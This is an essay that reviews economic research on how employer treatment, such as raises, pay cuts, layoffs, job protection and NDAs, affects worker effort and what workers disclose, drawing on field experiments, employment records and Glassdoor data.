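Many workers in laboratory gift-exchange games repay a good wage with extra effort. Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, tested whether workers in two real jobs would do the same.

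In the first, 19 students entered a university library's books into a database for six hours. The posters had advertised $12 an hour. Ten students received that, and the other nine learned just before starting that they would get $20. In the first ninety minutes, the better-paid students entered about 52 books each and the others about 41. By the second half of the day, the two groups were working at practically the same rate. Over the six hours, the raise increased output by 10 per cent and pay by 67 per cent, so each book cost 67 cents instead of 44.

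In the second job, 23 students raised money door to door for a research centre. Those whose pay had unexpectedly doubled to $20 an hour raised $11 an hour before lunch, against $6.40 for the others. After lunch they raised $7.03, against $6.63. Neither group raised as much as the centre paid them. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because 13 of the students came back the next morning, when they should have been rested, and the better-paid ones did no better than the others. Gneezy and List think people got used to the new wage and stopped regarding it as a gift.

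Both groups were small, as Gneezy and List stress. The early difference in the library is statistically significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. It is safer to conclude that the raise did not pay for itself than that goodwill lasts ninety minutes.

Gneezy and List announced the raise only after people had accepted the job, which kept the mix of workers the same and let them attribute any change in output to effort. A higher advertised wage also changes who takes a job. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026), an experiment with 3,030 online workers, most participants could swap a piece rate of 3 cents for a randomly chosen hourly wage. About 21 per cent accepted offers of $3 or less, and 74 per cent accepted offers above $10.

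### Cuts that last all day

Bosses can also pay less than a worker expects. *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, 2010) repeated the library job at a German university with 68 workers. The advertisement said pay was "projected" to be €15 an hour. On arrival, 25 workers learned they would get €15, 22 learned they would get €20, and 21 learned they would get €10. The experimenters gave no reason, and none of the workers asked for one.

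| Hourly pay | Books entered in six hours | Wage cost per book |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 219 | 55 cents |
| €15, as expected | 219 | 41 cents |
| €10 | 173 | 35 cents |

The wage cut reduced output by 21 per cent, and the gap lasted all day. The raise did not increase output. Workers with the lower wage made fewer mistakes, perhaps because they typed more slowly, so the loss in error-free entries was closer to 16 per cent.

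Kube and colleagues conclude that people punish bad treatment more than they reward good treatment. That would help to explain the laboratory results, in which low effort at low wages and high effort at high wages both count as reciprocity. But the last column of the table shows that the cut was still profitable on wages alone, because it reduced the wage bill by a third and output by only a fifth. Even the reduced wage of €10 was more than the €8 or so that student assistants in Germany usually earned. Had the cut taken the workers below that, some might have quit and left the work on the books unfinished.

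### What a gift is worth in extra effort

Output may be a poor measure of goodwill if people cannot easily work much faster. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments. In the first, 446 people stuffed envelopes in twenty-minute batches, mostly for charities. Adding a payment of 20 cents an envelope raised output by only 12 per cent. For the last two batches, a charity that had paid $7 a batch either kept that rate, doubled it, cut it to $3, or added a gift-wrapped thermos flask. None of these changes, including the cut, clearly affected output. Since even 20 cents an envelope raised output so little, gratitude or resentment would have to be very strong to have a visible effect.

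The other two experiments therefore measured whether people would stay longer. In one, 300 workers finished a two-hour job for $60, and the employer then asked whether they would carry on for up to an hour. Workers who got neither extra pay nor a gift stayed 2.5 minutes on average. An unexpected gift of $15 added 5.6 minutes. Workers offered 25 cents a minute instead of a gift stayed 15.6 minutes, at an average cost of $3.90. The gift cost almost four times as much and added less than half as much time. In the other experiment, 2,000 people checked addresses online, and a 40-cent gift again had a real effect, but a smaller one than a one-cent piece rate.

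DellaVigna and colleagues also varied how much the employer gained from the work. People stuffed 10 per cent more envelopes when a charity would use them than in practice rounds, so they cared whether their work was useful. But doubling the charity's gain made almost no difference. This fits poorly with an idea Cable and Charles explored, that a worker might escape the dilemma by giving some weight to the boss's payoff, because such a worker should try harder when the boss gains more. The people in these experiments behaved more as if they found doing a decent job satisfying in itself, whatever it was worth to the employer. A boss can benefit from that satisfaction without being generous, although workers may lose it if they are exploited.

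### Seeing coworkers lose their jobs

Workers may also react to how the boss treats someone else. Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the indirect effects of adverse employer behaviour on worker productivity*, rented a call centre in Germany and hired 195 people to conduct a telephone survey in two shifts, a week apart. Before the second shift, they dismissed a randomly chosen fifth of the workers in one group and told the rest that this was to save money. They also dismissed a fifth of a second group, but told the others only that there would be fewer staff. They dismissed no one from a third group.

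The workers who knew about the random layoffs were 12 per cent less productive in their second shift than those in the other groups, though they had lost nothing themselves. Heinz and colleagues paid everyone at the start of each shift and had said repeatedly that there would be no further work, so the remaining workers had no reason to fear for their wages or their future. The smaller group that heard no explanation worked as hard as the full group, so the drop cannot be explained by having fewer coworkers. The workers described the layoffs as unfair, and 43 personnel managers who heard about the experiment predicted the size of the reaction quite accurately on average.

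In Levin's theory, workers respond together to a broken promise as part of an agreement that protects them all, but the workers here responded without any agreement and with nothing left to protect. That gives a boss some reason to treat each worker fairly, even one who cannot retaliate. But the reaction may depend on the offence. Heinz and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Cohn and others, in which workers did not slow down when the employer cut the pay of their only teammate. Dismissing people by lottery is also harsher than most layoffs, in which managers usually give some reason for their choice.

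### Why the jobs were so short

The experimenters chose one-day jobs to limit the possible motives for slowing down. In a lasting job, an employee whose pay falls may slow down out of anger, as part of a trigger strategy, or because the job is now less worth keeping. Kube and colleagues told applicants that they could not be hired again, which left anger or disappointment as the likely motive. Heinz and colleagues set up a temporary call centre for the same reason, since people in an established firm who see a colleague dismissed will also wonder who is next.

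The experiments achieve this clarity by leaving out most of what a boss and employee have at stake. The students in the library would have received their $20 an hour however slowly they typed, and the job was over by evening. An employee who earns $8 an hour more than they could elsewhere, and works 2,000 hours a year, would lose $16,000 a year if dismissed. A raise that creates no goodwill might still work well as an efficiency wage, so the failure of the raise in the library is not evidence against Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, in which workers feel no gratitude.

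The effect of a pay cut over a longer job is harder to predict. Resentment that lasts six hours may fade within a month as people get used to the lower wage, or it may grow each payday. Employees who resent a cut can look for another job, and replacing them might cost more than the cut saves. But those who badly need the job may work as hard as before and hide what they think, which a worker guaranteed a day's pay has no need to do.

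The Mechanical Turk experiment also left out lasting relationships, because each worker could do only one task for an employer during that employer's hour. Although the site was designed for dealings between strangers, workers normally set alerts for employers they like, and employers invite back people whose work they trust.

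## Evidence from surveys, review sites and employment records

Surveys and employment records cover jobs that last for years and that people rely on to pay their rent, conditions that experiments cannot easily reproduce. But these workers were not assigned to their bosses at random, so a pattern in the data can have more than one explanation. If employees take more sick leave in jobs that tend to end soon, they may care less about a job they don't expect to keep, or people in poor health may struggle to get steadier work. The most informative records therefore follow similar workers through a change they did not choose, such as a new law or the end of a probation period.

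### Day labourers and unpaid wages

When a stranger hires a day labourer on a street corner, the deal is close to a one-shot game. *On the Corner*, the first national survey of day labourers in the United States, is based on interviews with 2,660 workers at 264 hiring sites. In the previous two months, 49 per cent had done at least a day's work for which the employer did not pay, according to *Nationwide survey of day labor hiring sites* (2006), a summary on the blog Working Immigrants. HR Daily Advisor's *Day Laborer Wage Concerns Highlighted In New Study* reports that 48 per cent said they were underpaid in the same period. In an earlier survey by Valenzuela (1999), about half of day labourers reported at least one case of non-payment.

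These are shares of workers, and the share of jobs that ended without pay was probably much smaller. The median worker earned $10 an hour and $700 a month, which suggests about 70 hours a month, or about 17.5 eight-hour days in two months. If each day was a separate job with the same risk of nonpayment, a risk of just under 4 per cent would leave 49 per cent of workers unpaid at least once. The true rate would be higher if employers repeatedly cheated the same vulnerable people. But most employers probably paid, as most badly rated employers did on Mechanical Turk.

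Besides the short duration of the jobs, the workers' immigration status is another possible reason for the cheating. About three quarters of them were in the country illegally, so many would have been afraid to complain to the authorities. An employer who knows this has little to fear from the law even if the job lasts for months.

Two thirds of day labourers worked repeatedly for the same employer, according to another summary of the survey, Working Immigrants' *Whom day laborers work for, what they do* (2006). The headline figures combine regular employers with strangers, so they cannot show which group cheated more. A regular employer might find it easier to cheat, because a labourer who expects more work may agree to wait to be paid.

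The survey also reached only people still looking for work at a hiring site, so it missed labourers whom fair contractors had taken on permanently. The workers who remained may therefore have had worse employers than day labourers in general, even if short jobs do not make employers behave worse.

### Before and after probation

The theory of repeated games predicts that employees will put in less effort after probation, when the boss can no longer easily dismiss them. They can expect to stay longer, but that prospect restrains them only if they could lose the job by behaving badly.

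Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The effect of employment protection on worker effort*, studied the weekly records of 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank had hired for office jobs. The law protected them against dismissal only after their twelfth week. Absence rose significantly once the protection began, particularly among men. In an earlier version, they reported that days absent per week more than doubled.

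The sudden rise helps to rule out some other explanations. If new employees were gradually learning how much absence their colleagues tolerate, or giving up on impressing future employers, absence should rise smoothly rather than jump at week 13. The bank also cannot have caused the rise by dismissing people who were often absent during probation, since that would have left the healthier or more conscientious employees.

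However, employees can be absent for reasons other than shirking. Some may have postponed minor medical treatment until their jobs were safe, although that would explain only a temporary rise in absence. Others may have come to work ill while the bank could still dismiss them. The threat of dismissal would then have changed their behaviour, but the bank would have gained less than the attendance records suggest, because ill employees get less done.

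Chicago made a change in the opposite direction in 2004, when its public schools and the teachers' union agreed that head teachers could dismiss staff with less than five years' experience for any reason, without the usual documentation and hearings. Jacob, in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, estimated that this reduced annual teacher absences by roughly 10 per cent. Part of that fall could come from selection, because dismissing the teachers who are absent most lowers average absence even if those who stay behave no differently. Either way the school has fewer absences, but only a change in the behaviour of those who stay would support the theory.

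Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, combined three cases because they did not think any one of them was conclusive. One concerned German public employees, who become very hard to dismiss once they have worked for fifteen years and reached 40. By then, few of them can be new to the job or unsure of its customs, so some of the doubts about the Italian bank do not apply.

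### Longer benefits and later retirement

A better outside option should also make employees less careful to protect their jobs. In Austria, workers who lose their jobs can normally claim unemployment benefit for up to 30 weeks, or 39 weeks from the age of 40 if they have worked for at least six of the past ten years. Even people dismissed for poor work or misconduct qualify. In *Outside Options and Worker Motivation*, Ahammer, Fahn and Stiftinger (2023) used this rule to test the theory of relational contracts, in which a worker's effort depends on how much more the worker and employer expect to gain together than apart.

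They used records of 4.7 million sick leaves that 558,290 people aged 25 to 45 took in the region of Upper Austria between 1998 and 2018. Sick leave becomes longer with age in any case, so they compared workers who qualified for the extra nine weeks with workers of the same age who had too little experience to qualify. Until about the age of 38, the length of sick leave rose at the same rate in both groups. After that it rose faster among those who qualified. The average difference was about 0.4 days per sick leave, or 5.4 per cent. (The paper's abstract says that sick leave rises by 0.28 per cent for each extra 1 per cent of benefit duration, but 5.4 per cent divided by the 30 per cent extension gives 0.18.)

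Wages did not change, so the workers were not reacting to a pay cut. Other results suggest that they had not simply become less healthy. The two groups had similar healthcare costs, and the longer benefits had no effect on sick leave for cancer. The effect was larger for colds and back pain, which a doctor cannot easily check, and for sick leave that began on a day with good weather.

Some of this support is weaker in the appendix to a revised version, Ahammer, Fahn and Stiftinger's *Outside options and worker effort*. The appendix also compares each worker's sick leaves with the same worker's earlier ones. In that comparison, sick leave lengthened by almost the same amount whether it began in good weather (0.35 days) or bad weather (0.33 days). The difference between diagnoses is also well within the margin of error. Healthcare costs rose by 55 euros or fell by 41, depending on how the calculation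 allowed for earlier trends. The result for cancer was still zero.

The theory also predicts who should react most. If a job is already likely to end, or is worth little more than the alternatives, a small improvement in the alternatives should have a larger effect on effort. Ahammer and colleagues found differences in the expected direction between occupations and firms, and the revised appendix gives the results by sex and parenthood:

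| Larger effect | Extra days per sick leave | Smaller effect | Extra days per sick leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar workers | 0.68 | White-collar workers | 0.16 |
| Shrinking firms | 0.42 | Growing firms | 0.30 |
| Low-wage firms | 0.55 | High-wage firms | 0.28 |
| Women | 0.70 | Men | 0.09 |
| Workers with children | 0.52 | Workers without children | 0.17 |

Blue-collar workers were much more likely to spend part of a year unemployed (26 per cent against 10 per cent), so a longer benefit period was worth more to them. Parents also receive a higher rate of benefit, up to 80 per cent of previous net income, compared with the usual minimum of 55 per cent.

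The near-absence of an effect among men is harder to explain, and it means the two groups of women may have been diverging for other reasons. Women made up 58 per cent of the workers who did not qualify and 35 per cent of those who did, and many people with gaps in their employment will have been bringing up children. If, from about the age of 38, the health or family duties of women with unbroken careers changed differently from those of the other women, the figures could look much the same.

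The effect starts before the benefit rule changes at 40, which adds to this doubt. An early start is consistent with the theory, since a worker of 38 who will soon have less to fear from dismissal already has less reason to protect the job. But a gradual change from 38 is much easier to attribute to something else than a sudden jump at exactly 40.

Ahammer and colleagues therefore tested the theory on pension reforms too. Austria gradually raised the age of early retirement from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 60 for women. A worker who has to stay longer has more future earnings to lose by upsetting the boss. Sick leaves in this older group averaged 12.2 days, and each extra year before early retirement shortened them by about 0.2 days after allowing for age. (The paper's text reports half a day, but according to its table, that estimate does not allow for age.) The effect was small even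 though this reform directly changed how long workers could expect to stay in work and gave them less time to prepare.

Few employers would notice differences this small between workers. The revised appendix puts the effect of the longer benefits at about 0.6 extra sick days a year. An American study of supermarket cashiers by Lusher, Schnorr and Taylor, which Ahammer and colleagues cite, also found a small effect. When cashiers could claim unemployment benefit for 18 more weeks, they took 2.4 seconds, or 2 per cent, longer over each transaction. Sick leave and scanning speed are only two of the ways people can hold back effort, but most employees do not seem to suddenly stop working well when dismissal becomes less costly.

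Two studies compare places and times with more and less unemployment. Cappelli and Chauvin found that a large American manufacturer had fewer disciplinary problems in places where unemployment was higher and where it paid more than other local employers. Lazear, Shaw and Stanton found that workers at an American services firm became more productive during the 2009 recession, especially in areas with high unemployment. Both results fit Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory that people work harder when they would lose more by being fired. But the results could also arise because a firm that pays well can choose more reliable applicants, and a firm in a recession may dismiss its slowest workers or have fewer people to share the work.

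### Broken promises after takeovers

Relational contracts are often easier to study when the two sides are separate firms. Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria studied Kenyan exporters who had long-running but informal agreements to supply roses to foreign buyers. Violence after the December 2007 election kept workers away from some farms, and the exporters there had to decide which buyers to let down. Their choices showed which relationships they most wanted to protect. They were more reliable with buyers they had supplied for longer, but only up to a point. A possible reason is that new buyers offered little future business, while the oldest customers already trusted them enough to forgive a missed delivery.

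As Ahammer and colleagues note, most research on relational contracts has used dealings between firms, because employment is harder to study. In the flower trade, records show who received the flowers, and Dutch auction prices show what an exporter could have earned by selling elsewhere. A firm has no market price for an afternoon's effort and seldom records what a manager hinted about promotion. A shock that threatens a job also tends to change the workload, the pay and the choice of who stays.

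A hostile takeover, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes, might serve as such a shock inside a firm. In 1988 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that some buyers profit from takeovers by breaking the old managers' promises to staff. If a firm has underpaid its young workers on the understanding that it will pay them more later, a new owner who never made that promise can cut their pay or dismiss them once they are older. Part of the shareholders' gain then comes from the employees, so a high takeover price does not prove that the new owners will run the firm better. Shleifer and Summers cited the airline TWA as an example, where staff accepted large pay cuts when the investor Carl Icahn took control.

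Economists then tried to measure how much of the profit from takeovers came from employees. Jeffrey Pontiff, Shleifer and Michael Weisbach looked at surplus money in company pension funds, which American employers could legally take back, although staff might have expected to share in it. New owners took it back more often after hostile takeovers than after friendly ones. Even when they did, the money came to only about a tenth of what the buyer had paid for the shares above their market price. Joshua Rosett compared union pay agreements before and after takeovers and found that union members' losses could explain only a small part of shareholders' gains.

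These tests suggest that breaking promises to staff was seldom the main source of profit, though it may have been in particular cases. Employers put pensions and union pay in writing, but a new owner could break a promise of promotion or job security without it showing in either set of records. On the other hand, firms in trouble are more likely to attract hostile bids, and their old managers might soon have had to break the same promises.

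### Why managers avoid cutting pay

Employers in a recession could often replace their staff for less than they pay them, yet pay cuts are rare. To find out why, the economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 managers, union leaders and others who dealt with employment in the north-eastern United States during the recession of the early 1990s. Managers usually said that a cut would damage morale and that their best people would leave as soon as they could. Many preferred layoffs because the people with most reason to be angry would no longer work there.

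The fears of Bewley's managers fit the experiment in the German library, although the pay cut there still lowered the wage cost of each book. Managers who worry about morale are presumably thinking of months of poor work, the cost of replacing people, and the loss of help that no contract requires. In the call-centre experiment, however, random layoffs reduced the output of the people who stayed. Bewley's managers thought such damage would pass, but the call-centre jobs ended too soon to test this.

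The interviews offer less support for Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory, in which fear of dismissal keeps people working. Managers told Bewley that they rarely motivated staff with threats, and that an atmosphere of fear did harm. Fear may still affect how people work, since employees may know that they could lose their jobs even if nobody mentions it, and a manager may prefer to believe that people work out of loyalty. The attendance records from Italy and Austria measure behaviour that managers might not see or want to admit.

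Insurance could also explain steady wages. Fahn and colleagues describe an older theory in which employees dislike risk and accept lower pay on average in return for pay that does not fall in bad times. A firm that cuts wages in a recession breaks this understanding, and in the next boom it can no longer keep people for less than the market rate. To protect that future saving, the firm keeps its promise even if a pay cut would make nobody angry. But the theory concerns what wages will buy, so it cannot easily explain why employers avoid cutting the sum on the payslip while letting inflation reduce its value. Resentment at a visible cut may explain that better.

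Bewley's interviews cannot measure how much damage a pay cut would do. Most employers had avoided general cuts, so many of the managers were predicting a reaction they had never seen. Bewley found that employees would accept a cut if they believed it would save the firm or a large number of jobs. Employees can therefore see the same cut as a betrayal in a profitable firm and as fair treatment in one that is about to close.

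### Why bad reviews are scarce

A boss's reputation protects recruits only if people who know about bad treatment talk about it. On Glassdoor, where workers review their employers, job seekers can mark a review as helpful. Sockin and Sojourner (2023), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, found that job seekers valued negative information most, and that it was also the riskiest for workers to supply. An employee who complains about a boss may lose the job, or may need a reference from that boss years later.

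Reviewers can stay anonymous and choose whether to show their job title and location. In the 2020 draft of their study, Sockin and Sojourner found that people hid these details more often when the review was negative, when they still worked for the employer, and when the firm was small enough for a manager to guess who had written the review. The pattern held across reviews by the same person, so differences between secretive and open people cannot fully explain it. Job seekers found reviews without these details less helpful, so reviewers who protected themselves this way also made their warnings less useful.

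Glassdoor provides some evidence that people who volunteer reviews leave out bad news. People who read enough reviews must write one before they can see more. Marinescu and colleagues, whose work Sockin and Sojourner cite, found that reviewers who faced this requirement gave lower ratings on average than volunteers. The volunteers may have been happier in their jobs, or people with complaints may have needed a push before they would risk posting a review.

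Job seekers would have reason to value bad reviews more than good ones even if employees were not afraid to write them. Most people would rather avoid a terrible job than improve their chances of an excellent one, and they can already find praise in job advertisements, which read more like positive reviews than negative ones. Stronger evidence that reviewers fear retaliation is that they hide their details most when a boss could easily identify and hurt them.

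Small firms probably have more reason than large ones to discourage bad reviews. In the published study, higher ratings brought more applications only to smaller firms. This fits evidence from Mechanical Turk, where ratings mattered most for employers whom few workers already knew. But reviewers also find it hardest to stay anonymous at small firms, so job seekers may get the least information about the employers they most need to know about.

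### When states limited non-disclosure agreements

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) cites an estimate that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) cover 57 per cent of American workers. Companies use these contracts to protect trade secrets, but broad versions also discourage workers from describing how the company treated them. Laws that stop employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020.

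*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin and colleagues, 2026) compares industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer, before and after the laws, and checks whether the gap between them changed more in the three states than elsewhere. Simply comparing the ratings of firms with and without NDAs would show little, because those firms differ in many other ways. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), average ratings fell by about 6 per cent, which would take a firm from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. The part of the review for criticism became about 8 per cent longer, while the part for praise stayed the same length.

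Most of the fall was among firms that already had low ratings, and the gap between good and bad employers widened. This fits the theory that hidden conduct makes a reputation less useful. When recruits cannot tell which firms silence their staff, a fair employer gets little credit for having no bad reviews. However, Sockin and colleagues called their evidence on the gap somewhat noisy in the 2022 draft.

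Sockin and colleagues thought ratings more likely fell because workers had become more willing to report bad treatment than because employers had started to behave worse. The laws had given employers more reason to treat workers well. They also found that reviewers became about 20 per cent less likely to hide their details, as one would expect if reviewers were less afraid. News coverage may also have contributed, since many workers probably learned about NDAs from reports about the film producer Harvey Weinstein and the #MeToo movement. Sockin and colleagues attributed 20 to 30 per cent of the changes in ratings and in hidden details to this coverage.

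Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that the press also published more articles about affected firms after such laws, especially about legal disputes and social responsibility, and that the tone was more negative. The increase was mostly among firms with large workforces that journalists already followed closely. The change in coverage makes it less likely that the change in ratings came from something peculiar to Glassdoor, though journalists in those states may also have become more interested in the subject.

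More openness should eventually make employers behave better, since they have more to lose when staff can talk. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, tested this in 13 states that limited NDAs between 2018 and 2020. They compared workplaces of the same firm in states with and without such laws, including workplaces on either side of a state border. In the states with the laws, vacancies filled faster, staff turnover fell, and measures of workplace safety and other conditions improved.

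If this is right, workers wrote more negative reviews while conditions improved, and anyone who judged employers by their average rating would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The same problem affects surveys of wage theft and harassment, where a rise in complaints can mean more misconduct or less fear of reporting it.

The pandemic began just as the last of these laws came into force, and it changed hiring and safety differently across states and kinds of work. Comparing workplaces across a state border reduces this problem, but neighbouring states often had different pandemic rules. DeHaan and colleagues also report an improvement in profits, but this is less certain than the other results because they could not compare profits between workplaces of the same firm.

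Other research on bad publicity has had mixed results. deHaan and colleagues cite a study by Dube and Zhu, which found that negative Glassdoor reviews led firms to treat employees better, as measured by ratings of corporate social responsibility. They also cite one by Koenraadt and colleagues, which found that firms did not improve safety after workers criticised it on the site. Employees who complained about safety online also seem to have made fewer complaints to inspectors, who could have forced their employers to act.
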